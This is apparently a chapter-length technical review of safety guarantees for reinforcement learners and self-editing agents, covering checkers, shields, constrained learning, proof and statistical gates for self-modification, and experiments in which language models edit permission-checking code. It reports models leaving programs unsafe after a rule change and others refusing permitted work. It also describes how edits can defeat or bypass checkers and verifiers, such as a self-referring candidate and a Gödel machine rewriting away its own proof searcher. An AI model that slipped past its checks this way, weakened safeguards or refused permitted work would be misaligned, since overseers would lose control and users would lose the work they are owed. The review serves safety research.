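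The assumption also covers only a single checker on a single path to the motors. Wan and colleagues say the risk calculation would have to be redone for several checkers on separate channels, like the rover's.

Most of the difficulty now lies in η. The theorem takes as given which actions are safe, how well the fallback works and how large the design risk is. η has to cover slippery floors, limits that change during a run and models that go out of date, and it must hold for every proposer. Suppose engineers run the robot with one planner for a year and find that its state estimates are almost always accurate. A new planner might send the robot more often to the dark corner where the cameras work badly, and the old figure wouldn't apply to it. Designers can replace the proposer without a new safety argument only if their risk estimates never relied on how the old one behaved.

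### What the checker can't observe

The theorem also requires a checker whose setwise risk is small, and sometimes no useful checker of that kind can exist. Suppose an aisle is either clear or blocked by a pallet that the sensors barely detect. Driving in is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Three quantities matter:

- The setwise risk ᾱ limits the probability that the checker admits driving in when the aisle is blocked.
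- The lost usefulness β is the probability that it refuses when the aisle is clear.
- The distinguishability δ measures how differently the sensors respond in the two cases. It is 0 if the readings follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

Wan and colleagues prove that ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1. When the aisle is blocked, the checker admits driving in with probability at most ᾱ. When the aisle is clear, the readings differ only by δ, so this probability is at most δ higher. Usefulness, 1 − β, is therefore at most ᾱ + δ.

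With a risk of 0.01 and a distinguishability of 0.1, usefulness is at most 0.11, so the checker must turn the robot away from a clear aisle at least 89% of the time. A checker can reach this limit with a simple sensor that gives an all-clear signal 11% of the time when the aisle is clear and 1% of the time when it is blocked, if it admits the robot only on that signal. To admit the robot to a clear aisle 90% of the time at the same risk, the checker would need a distinguishability of at least 0.89.

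The proof covers every rule for turning readings into decisions, so no algorithm can avoid this problem. More readings can help, but slowly. For sensors with a linear response and normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on distinguishability that grows with the square root of the number of readings, so quadrupling the readings only doubles the limit. If no available measurement responds to the difference, repeating the measurements does not help.

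Safe operation is still possible despite the inequality, but the designers may have to remove the ambiguity in advance, for example with a barrier that keeps pallets out of the aisle. Alternatively, the checker could admit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as creeping forward slowly enough to stop on contact, if light contact is harmless. If there is no such action, the fallback has to take over, and the robot waits outside the aisle even though it may well be clear.

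## What can reinforcement learners that set subgoals guarantee?

A checker needs a model to work out which actions are safe, and for many tasks nobody has written one. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns from experience which behaviour completes the task and which breaks the limits. Some of these agents also set their own subgoals. Their guarantees mostly concern averages and probabilities, so they are weaker than invariance.

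Researchers usually describe the learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

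### A limit on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for undesirable steps and a limit d on the total. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, the learner must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, discounted in the same way as the reward.

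This is a limit on an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still break the rule that the cost represents. Suppose each delivery by a warehouse robot is one episode, a collision has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. If the robot collides once in 1% of its deliveries, its expected cost is 0.01. It meets a limit of 0.01, but will have about 100 collisions over 10,000 deliveries. Low-cost episodes can also offset very high-cost ones. With a limit of 25, a policy may have a cost of zero in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth.

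Discounting weakens the constraint further. If γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at step 500 every time also meets the limit of 0.01.

A limit of zero on the average cost comes much closer to invariance because, if costs are never negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. But the learner has to estimate the average from samples. After 300 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. The average also depends on the robot's tasks. A policy that meets its limit on trips across open floor may exceed it once the robot starts choosing waypoints along the walls.

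### Learning a price for violations

The simplest way to train such an agent is to subtract a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward, but λ is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. With λ = 1, the robot incurred huge costs, and with λ = 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

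Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training. After each batch of experience, the new value is

λ + α(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative,

where α is a learning rate. With a limit of 25 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Such methods can converge to a policy that meets the limit, but the theory doesn't cover the policies the agent uses on the way there.

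Those policies often exceed the limit because λ adjusts only after costs have risen. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run, and its costs rose faster than λ increased. Starting with λ = 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its reward.

Later experiments show the same problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured how often learners violated their safety constraint during training. On CarButton, a simulated driving task, the standard Lagrangian method had a violation rate of about 90%. The paper's method, which adjusts λ using a technique from control engineering, reduced this to about 50%. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pronounced oscillations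 in two Lagrangian methods, one with a single λ and one with a network that sets λ separately for each state.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every policy during training. Their method, constrained policy optimization, limits how far each update can move the policy. Within that range, it uses data from the old policy to predict each new policy's reward and cost, then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the cost limit.

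The prediction can be wrong because a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true expected cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured by the average difference between the old and new action probabilities, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that switching to the new policy for a single action can cause in any state.

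The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the expected cost can exceed the limit by as much as 1,400ε, or 140 if ε is 0.1. If the cost at each time step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps the expected cost within the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical.

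The working algorithm approximates the update and estimates its terms from samples, so it sometimes produces a policy that exceeds the limit. The next ordinary update can sometimes correct this. If no permitted update would bring the predicted cost back within the limit, the algorithm makes one aimed solely at reducing the cost. In tests with three simulated robots, the method held the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it in the simpler tasks, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. This is a clear improvement in training, but the method still controls only the average cost over episodes.

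### Learning behind a shield

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions, so it can prevent violations even before the learner has learned anything. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The car moved three pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield took two seconds to compute, and its only input was a signal showing which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed. The unshielded car's reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end.

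When the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalize the action the learner proposed or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the learner has no reason to stop proposing that action, so an agent with a perfect record may have learned a policy that would crash immediately without the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay in place after training under either option.

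*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reports similar tests in grid worlds with randomness. The shield permits an action only if its risk is below a threshold. Risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. In one world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping down a tile's slope. Averaged over five runs, agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early. Unshielded agents ended with reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

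The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk can build up over a run. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a tile where one step carries a 1% risk of falling in and the next step could take it to complete safety. Each risky step passes a threshold of 0.01, but after 100 of them the agent has a 63% chance of having fallen in. A threshold of zero prevents this if the agent starts where a zero-risk action exists, because each such action leads only to states with another one. This is the same inductive argument as for a safe set. Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of zero in their second world, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. Their shield was based on the opponent's worst possible moves, and the agent learned to reach its goal while persistently avoiding the opponent.

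All of this requires a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes agents that learn one during training. They committed violations early on, while the model's uncertainty estimates were still poor. By the end of training, the shield prevented every violation in the tests, although the policy was still unsafe without it.

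### Learners that set their own subgoals

A learner that has to act for hundreds of steps before earning a reward may never discover how to earn it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning therefore divides the work between two policies. The high-level policy sets a subgoal every few steps. The low-level policy picks the actions to reach it and earns its own reward for getting closer.

Designers can add safety at either level. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds it at the high level. A learned critic estimates the probability that each option, a ready-made behaviour that runs for many steps, will lead to a violation. In a driving task where the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, the streets around a school, this shield cut violations by 87% compared with an unconstrained learner and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian one. With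 a critic trained in advance, the agent committed almost no violations. This shield depends on the accuracy of its critic's estimates, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues derived their shield from a model.

In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) let the high-level policy invent subgoals. They train a cost model, a neural network that estimates the probability that a nearby state is safe, and reward the high-level policy for choosing subgoals that the model rates as likely to be safe. With this reward alone, the policy set subgoals that were safe but hard to reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. They therefore added a cost critic, which estimates how much cost the agent will incur by the end of the episode if it pursues the subgoal, and weighted it with a Lagrange multiplier. Another network discourages subgoals that are too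 many steps away.

The route to a safe subgoal can still be dangerous, for example if the robot accelerates too hard. To reduce this risk, the low-level policy trains partly in imagination, where a learned world model predicts the result of a random number of steps towards the subgoal and the cost model scores the final state. When Gorbov and colleagues removed this imagined training, the agent's costs varied more from run to run.

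Tests of the method used a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes, where each step too close to a wall drew a penalty of 1, and an arm that had to push an object past a hazardous area.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 | 200 |
| Pushing an object | 42% | 12.8 | 25 |

Learners with a single policy instead of two levels did much worse. In the C-shaped maze, three of them had low costs but never reached the goal, because the robot mostly stood still. The best of the others, which practised reaching intermediate subgoals after it failed, succeeded 38% of the time, at an average cost of 83.6. This suggests that a separate high-level policy can help an agent finish a long task within its limit, since the low-level policy then has to get only shorter stretches of behaviour right.

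But none of this proves invariance. An episode in the mazes lasts at most 500 steps, so an average cost of 183 means the robot spent more than a third of that time where it wasn't supposed to be, and still met its limit. The result for the C-shaped maze is 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, it is too large for all the costs to lie between 0 and 25, so some exceeded the limit even though the average did not.

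The method also has no component that rejects a subgoal. Safety is one term in a sum, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. The cost model has to learn from examples of unsafe states. Training begins with 30,000 random steps, after which the model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. A subgoal in a part of the maze the robot hasn't seen may therefore score well because the model is wrong about it.

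### From a task requirement to subtask requirements

A different approach gives a theorem about the whole task. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) develops it for agents that observe their full state, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends it to agents that observe only part of it. The designer divides the task into subtasks and trains a separate learner for each. Each subtask has entry conditions (the states where its learner may start), exit conditions (the states the learner has to reach) and a time limit.

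In the high-level model, each learner is a single action. Learner c reaches its exit with probability p_c, and otherwise the whole task fails. This makes the model a parametric Markov decision process, in which some probabilities are left as unknowns. A meta-policy sets the subgoals by choosing which learner to run next.

If the task must succeed with probability 0.95, an optimization program can compute p_c, the success probability required of each learner. It minimizes the sum of these probabilities, provided that some meta-policy still reaches the goal with probability 0.95. Learners that the chosen plan doesn't use have a requirement of zero and don't need training.

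Suppose the warehouse robot must cross the floor, pick up a box and bring it to the dock, in that order. The three success probabilities must multiply to at least 0.95, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so each learner needs the cube root of 0.95, about 0.983. If the learner that picks up boxes never exceeds 0.97, the program fixes its value there and solves again. The other two now need √(0.95/0.97), about 0.990, so their failure rates must fall from 1.7% to 1.0%. If the box learner stays below 0.95, the whole task can't reach 0.95 even if the other two learners never fail. The robot then needs another route to the goal, or the designer has to accept a lower probability or divide the task differently.

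In general, the algorithm repeatedly trains one learner, typically the one furthest below its required success rate, then estimates that learner's success rate and recalculates the requirements for all learners. It never sets a learner's requirement below the rate that learner has already achieved. Once a learner has used up its training budget, its requirement can't exceed that rate either.

### What the theorem assumes

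By the theorem, if each learner succeeds with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states, the real system completes the task with at least the probability that the high-level model predicts. The proof follows a plan step by step. The first learner reaches its exit with probability at least p₁. The second learner can start from any state that meets the first learner's exit conditions, and it succeeds from there with probability at least p₂, so both succeed with probability at least p₁p₂. By induction, a plan of any length succeeds with probability at least the product of its learners' bounds. If the meta-policy makes random choices, the proof adds up the probabilities of all the plans that reach the goal.

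This argument requires that, for any two subtasks, the exit conditions of one either lie entirely inside the entry conditions of the other or don't overlap them at all. Suppose a robot's first subtask ends anywhere in a loading bay, but the second can start only if the robot is facing the shelf. A robot that arrives facing the wrong way has completed the first subtask, but the second learner's success rate doesn't apply to it. The designer has to make facing the shelf part of the first subtask's exit conditions or train the second learner to start facing any direction. The system also has to detect when a learner reaches its exit and stop it there.

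A learner's success rate applies to a single subtask, so it stays valid when the plan changes. The agent can therefore switch subgoals and calculate a new guarantee from the same rates. But it can choose only from the subtasks the designer has defined. A subgoal it invented would have no entry conditions, exit conditions or success rate.

### The labyrinth experiment

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth with 12 subtasks, most of which involved crossing a room. The agent had to have a 0.95 probability of reaching the goal without touching lava, and each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The program first chose the four learners for the shortest route, which led through rooms with lava. One of them had to cross a lava room with probability 0.97, but it succeeded only 88% of the time after using its whole budget of 500,000 training steps.

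The program then revised the requirements and switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. The new route needed five learners that the old plan had barely used or not used at all, each with a required success probability of 0.99 (0.99⁵ is about 0.951). All five met the requirement, and the estimated success rate for the whole task rose above 0.95. Training took fewer than two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single learner trained on the entire task. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because only their system received the entry and exit conditions in advance.

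A further test used four labyrinths built from the same six kinds of room, in which the agent had to roll a ball to the goal. By the fourth labyrinth, the system already had a learner for every room it needed. Without taking a step there, it predicted that it would meet the requirement.

However, the success rates used in the theorem are estimates. Neary and colleagues ran each learner 300 times from random entry states. If a learner succeeds in 297 of 300 runs, its true rate could be as low as 0.974 at the 95% confidence level. Five learners at that rate would complete the task with probability 0.88. To establish a rate of 0.99 with the same confidence, a learner would have to succeed in all 300 runs. Random entry states also give a learner's average success rate, but the theorem requires its rate from the worst entry state. A learner that always succeeds from nine entry states and succeeds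 90% of the time from the tenth averages 0.99, but only 0.90 can be used in the theorem. In the discrete labyrinth, measurements of the whole system closely matched the predictions, so these problems had little effect there.

Even with exact success rates, the theorem wouldn't make lava avoidance an invariant. A run that touches lava counts as a failure, just like one that runs out of time, and the requirement permits failure in 5% of runs. A designer who wants the agent never to touch lava would also need a shield, and would then have to measure the success rates with the shield in place, because the shield changes what each learner can do.

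### Learners that depend on each other

In the labyrinth, the learners take turns. If several learners act at the same time, one learner's success may depend on what the others do. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this with contracts between the learners, like those between the rover's mission planner and its navigation component.

*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to two learners that must both meet their requirements with at least a given joint probability. Each requirement is an automaton that tracks progress, and coarse models describe how the subsystems can behave. When a coarse model allows several next states, the analysis assumes the worst one. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* applies the same kind of reasoning to shields, an approach that Pranger and Könighofer describe as a way to handle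 larger groups of agents.

Suppose two robots share a crossing, and each completes its delivery with probability at least 0.98 as long as the other never stops there. If neither ever stops there, both deliveries succeed with probability at least 0.96, even if their failures are related. Either robot can change its destination without affecting the other's guarantee, as long as it still never stops at the crossing. A weaker restriction would give each robot more freedom, but the other would have to plan for worse behaviour and might no longer reach 0.98.

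## Can an agent rewrite its own plan or code and stay within its constraints?

A learner that updates its policy changes how likely it is to take each action, while an agent that edits its own plan or code can also change which actions are possible. Each edit therefore requires a check that the safety proof still covers every step, which a computer can do exactly if the plan is small enough.

### Rechecking a plan after each edit

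Gordon represents an agent's plan as a finite automaton, which lists the actions allowed in each state and the state that follows each action. Before the agent starts work, a model checker searches every state the plan can reach and confirms that the constraint holds. The agent then adapts its plan through small edits and rechecks it after each one.

In Gordon's example, a rover on another planet carries samples to a lander, which sends data to Earth. The rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. The rover's plan has states for receiving and delivering, and the lander's has states for transmitting, pausing and receiving.

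If the transmitter is damaged and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, it doesn't need to recheck anything, because every sequence of actions that the new plan allows was already possible under the old one, and none of those broke the constraint. The same argument covers an edit that narrows the conditions for moving from one state to another. Gordon proves that such edits preserve any property that temporal logic can express, including liveness properties.

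Now suppose the lander instead edits its plan so that it can transmit in its receiving state. One step after the start, the rover can be in its delivering state while the lander is in its receiving state. At the next step, the lander may transmit while the rover delivers. The edit adds sequences that the model checker never examined, so the agent has to recheck the plan.

Gordon shows that redirecting a step preserves bans on actions within a single plan, but can break them when each agent edits its own plan and the plans run together. Suppose the lander stays in its transmitting state after it transmits, instead of moving on to receiving. It gains no new action and reaches no new state of its own, so any ban on its own actions still holds. But the rover may have moved on to delivering in the meantime, and the lander can now transmit again while the rover delivers.

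Even the result about deletion doesn't guarantee safety on a moving machine, because it covers only the sequences that remain. Suppose the warehouse robot deletes braking at x = 8 and v = 2, where braking is its only safe action. The automaton then has no continuation that could break the rule, but the real robot rolls into the wall. Gordon notes that a learner has to check that an edit leaves a usable plan. For the robot, this means checking that every state in the safe set still has a safe action.

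Rechecking from scratch can be slow, so Gordon wrote algorithms that examine only what an edit could have affected. If an edit allows one more action on an existing transition, the algorithm for a ban checks whether that action is on the forbidden list. For a rule such as "whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives", the algorithm accepts a new action only if the action can't create an obligation to receive and can't replace the step that fulfils one.

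Gordon timed the algorithms on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 joint states. For rules of the "eventually" kind, the full check took about 2,870 seconds and the quick one took 0.000006 seconds, making it about half a billion times faster. The comparison is a little unfair because the full check listed every violation, over 12,000 on average, while the quick one only accepts or rejects the edit. Half of the quick check's verdicts on these plans were false alarms, as were a third on smaller plans. But it never passes a bad edit, and it is fast enough that an agent can try another edit when one is rejected.

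This speedup requires the agents to share a single plan. When each agent edits its own plan, other incremental algorithms apply. For bans, these were still hundreds of times faster than a full check.

### Gödel machines

A program that can loop, call tools and write more code may have no finite list of states to search. The classic proposal for such programs is to require a proof before each edit. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, such as expected future reward. It searches possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite is better than continuing to search. Because this comparison includes every alternative that further search might find,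 Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal.

The proof searcher is itself part of the code that the machine may rewrite. Schmidhuber notes in a later overview (2006) that an optimal rewrite could even destroy it. A proof about utility therefore doesn't protect a separate constraint. If the utility function is expected reward, the machine could accept a rewrite that earns more, even if it removes the checker or makes the agent occasionally hit a wall. To keep an invariant, the designer would have to require a proof of the invariant as well.

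Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain. In 2006, Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation existed. Later self-editing systems use test results to evaluate their edits. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents.

### Replacing the proof with a statistical test

Test results are noisy, so an agent that tries enough edits will find some that look good by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit δ on the probability of ever accepting an edit that isn't an improvement, and gives each test a share of that limit. One option is to allow the k-th test an error probability of δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first three tests get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the shares never add up to more than 0.05 however long the agent runs.

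The agent freezes a candidate, reserves the next share of the allowed error probability, and compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that share. Failed tests use up their shares too. The proof adds up the error probabilities. Later proposals can depend on earlier results because each test draws its data after the candidate is fixed.

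The shrinking shares make small improvements hard to detect. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test with up to 512 observations detected a modest gain 29% of the time at an error level of 0.05, but less than 5% of the time at the level allotted to the tenth test.

In 2,000 simulated runs of a small tuning problem, each lasting 40 rounds, an agent that adopted whatever did well in a quick screening made at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of the runs. With the statistical certificate, this never happened. The certificate's final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening alone and 47.2% for rejecting every change, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations as screening. A simpler method that tested every candidate at a fixed level of 0.05 did just as well with fewer evaluations than the certificate. The experiment is therefore good evidence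 for confirming edits on fresh data, but not for the shrinking shares, whose benefit is a guarantee over the whole run.

In a run with a real image classifier, the gate accepted an update that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It then rejected the next candidate, which looked 0.4 points better during development but no better on the confirmation data.

Unlike the original Gödel machine, this one isn't allowed to edit its own verifier. The evaluator, the access to test data and the record of used shares sit in a protected layer, and the theorem assumes that candidates can't bypass or rewrite that layer. The theorem also applies to an average score, so it doesn't rule out rare catastrophic losses, and a limit on average cost has the same weakness.

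An edit can also raise the score but damage the agent's ability to learn later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a learner that fits curves to data and may increase their complexity whenever this helps. Without a limit on complexity, the learner can end up with a family of curves so flexible that no fixed amount of data guarantees good predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second gate, a cap on complexity. The cap is an invariant on the edits, and in this example a program can check it by comparing two numbers.

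### A candidate that defeats every checker

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no checker of edits can be both sound and complete. A checker is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The proof assumes that the checker is itself a program and always finishes with a verdict.

The proof uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program given the input 0 eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

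1. Let the current program p output 0, so its score is 0.
2. Build a candidate q that runs the checker on the proposal to replace p with q. If the verdict is "accept", q outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", q outputs 1. A standard theorem of computability, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. Suppose the checker accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the checker is not sound.
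4. Suppose the checker rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the checker is not complete.

The checker always finishes, so q does too, and one of the two cases must hold. Moser and colleagues also provide a machine-checkable version of the proof. The same construction works for a constraint, using a candidate that breaks the constraint if the checker accepts it and would have kept the constraint if the checker rejects it.

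Several natural repairs fail. Asking the checker only to find one good edit among the suggestions doesn't help, because a proposer can build the same trap into its suggestions. A randomized checker that errs at most a third of the time fails too, because a computer could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would give a perfect checker without randomness. Hiding the checker's code stops a proposer from constructing q directly, but q still exists, and a proposer that observes enough verdicts can learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't apply to a human reviewer, who is not a program that always finishes, though this doesn't make human reviewers reliable.

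### Rejecting when in doubt

If the checker wrongly accepts q, an unsafe program runs, but if it wrongly rejects q, the agent only misses an improvement and keeps its old program. A designer who cares most about the constraint can therefore give up completeness and keep soundness.

A checker can be sound, meaning it never accepts an unsafe edit, by rejecting everything. A more useful checker accepts an edit only if it comes with a proof of safety that a simple program can verify. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions that separate these cases. Over an endless series of edits, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe one must add up to a finite total, and the expected number of good edits accepted must be infinite. Both checkers meet the first condition with a total of zero, but the one that rejects everything fails the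 second.

Moser and colleagues show that a proof-based checker always misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can work through all possible proofs and so list every edit the checker would accept. But no computer can list every true improvement, because that would require recognising every current program that runs forever without an answer. If the checker missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list by hand would make the list complete, which is impossible. The checker may still accept infinitely many improvements.

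An agent can therefore edit itself without limit and still preserve an invariant, but it will miss some improvements. How many it misses depends on the kinds of edit it makes. Gordon's deletions need no proof, and when a separate checker enforces a constraint on the agent's actions, nothing needs to be proved about the code that proposes them.

### Tests with a time limit

Practical checkers stop each test after a fixed time. Moser and colleagues prove that this restores both guarantees for the measured score. If the checker runs each candidate for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of candidates, it can try them all and pick one that scores higher. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole checker within T steps, and the checker takes longer than that.

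But the measured score may move away from the true one. Suppose an agent initially solves all ten of its tasks correctly, but each slightly too slowly to meet the time limit. Each edit makes one solution fast enough and another incorrect.

| Edits accepted | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
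| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every edit the checker accepts meets its criterion, but by the end the agent has lost half of its abilities. This happens even if nobody designs an edit to get past the checker. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal tasks that the agent could once complete slowly but no longer can.

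A time limit has the same effect on a safety test. A test that lasts 1,000 steps will pass an edit that leads the robot into a wall at step 2,000. An inductive proof covers every step, however long the robot runs.

### When the rules change after the test

A self-editing agent can keep its old program, just as a reference governor can keep its old target, but this is safe only if the old program is still safe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the old program is no longer safe.

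Researchers gave language models small programs that check permissions before acting, for example before reading protected data, and asked the models to make the programs more efficient without weakening any check. A full permission check took 12 units, while checking whether an access token's version number had changed took one. An obvious improvement is to store the result of the first full check and repeat it only when the version number changes. This approach passed every initial test.

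After four rounds of editing, Zhang and colleagues introduced a new permission rule. In one variant, permission could depend on a grant held further up a chain. Revoking that grant cancelled the permission but left the token's version number unchanged, so a program with a stored result would keep acting without permission.

The experiment covered 72 editing histories, 24 for each of three models. Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The original programs, which ran the full check every time, were correct in all 72 histories. In a separate experiment on other tasks, where the rules stayed fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs had been correct in all 792 states that Zhang and colleagues recorded, so a good record under the old rules was poor evidence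 of how programs would behave under the new one.

Recovery depended on how the system chose which program to run. A system that tested its current program and the latest edits against the new rule recovered almost at once. But some self-improving systems keep an archive of past programs and rank them by stored scores. Zhang and colleagues varied whether such a system repeated the tests on the program it was about to edit, the program it was about to run, or both. After six more rounds, the results for the 72 histories were as follows.

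| Retests the program it edits | Retests the program it runs | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Retesting only the program that the system was about to edit made no difference to safety, because the system still ran the old program. Retesting the program that it was about to run removed every failure that the updated tests could detect.

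The same thing happened with components from two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 archives, the stored scores kept the same unsafe program in use through 100 edits, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. In one archive, the third edit produced the unsafe program, and the ninth and thirteenth edits produced correct ones. The unsafe program scored zero on the new tests but still ranked first by its stored score. When Zhang and colleagues refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit without writing any new code.

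Refreshing the scores led all 48 archives to select programs that passed the updated tests. Three of these programs were still unsafe on independent tests with more complicated sequences of events. One stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all requests, so checking request A made an outdated decision about request B look current.

Tests also have to keep up with changes to rules and models. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes rerunning the original safety checks, unmodified, at each release of an agent system, and reports that they held over six further releases. Rerunning old checks can catch an edit that breaks an old rule, but not a stored permission that only a new rule makes invalid. *Masked Erosion* (2026) shows that tests can also miss an edit that deletes a redundant safeguard. If the current language model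 would refuse a dangerous request anyway, a behavioural test cannot detect that the code blocking the request is gone. The loss may show only when someone replaces the model.

### Rejected edits and running programs

A checker can detect that a program fails and still leave it running. Many systems follow what Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule, which keeps the current program if no candidate passes. The rule applies even when the current program has just failed the tests.

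To isolate the effect, one experiment used 42 programs that had already become unsafe under an unchanged set of rules. GPT and Sonnet each proposed two repairs for every program. In 14 cases, the checker rejected the current program and both repairs. The keep rule left the unsafe program in use in all 14, while falling back on the original program made all 14 safe. The candidates and test results were identical under both rules, so only the choice of which program to run can explain the difference.

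A longer experiment followed 198 histories. After full testing began, unsafe programs remained in use 346 times, almost all with Qwen as the editor. A stricter checker would not have helped, because each time the checker had correctly rejected everything and the same failed code ran again under the keep rule.

A self-editing agent therefore needs a fallback, like a machine with an untrusted controller, and the fallback has to pass the current tests. In the experiment with the new permission rule, Zhang and colleagues looked up the last program in each history that had passed all the old tests, and 20 of the 72 were unsafe under the new rule. They recommend validated rollback, which searches the history for a program that passes the current tests. If there is none, it pauses the agent, which works only where doing nothing is safe. In another experiment, a new requirement invalidated every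 earlier program, including the original. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions until the editor produced a repair, which took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

The choice of which program to edit next also matters. The models that had produced the same 42 failures tried to fix them with the keep rule still in place. After six rounds of repairing the failed code, they left 14 programs unsafe. When they started again from the original program instead, they left one unsafe.

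These precautions still allowed useful improvement. Over 288 histories with fixed rules, validated rollback always ended with a fully correct program and cut the resources needed to run it by 43.5% on average. Editing for efficiency with weaker early tests and the keep rule saved 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. These figures don't count the resources used for testing, which exceed the savings if each version does little work before the next edit. If each version handles 100 batches of work, validated rollback reduces total resource use, including testing, by about 35%.

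All these results rest on tests, so "safe" means that no test found an unauthorised action. Zhang and colleagues supplied the updated tests as soon as the rule changed. A deployed agent might learn of a new rule much later and would run unsafe code until then.

They also tried a guard that checked consent at the moment of each action, whatever the program had decided. The guard was part of the environment, so the models couldn't edit it. It prevented every unauthorised action in the final tests, but only 253 of the 288 final programs were fully correct, because some no longer completed work they had permission to do.

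## Would an agent keep its constraints if nothing outside it enforced them?

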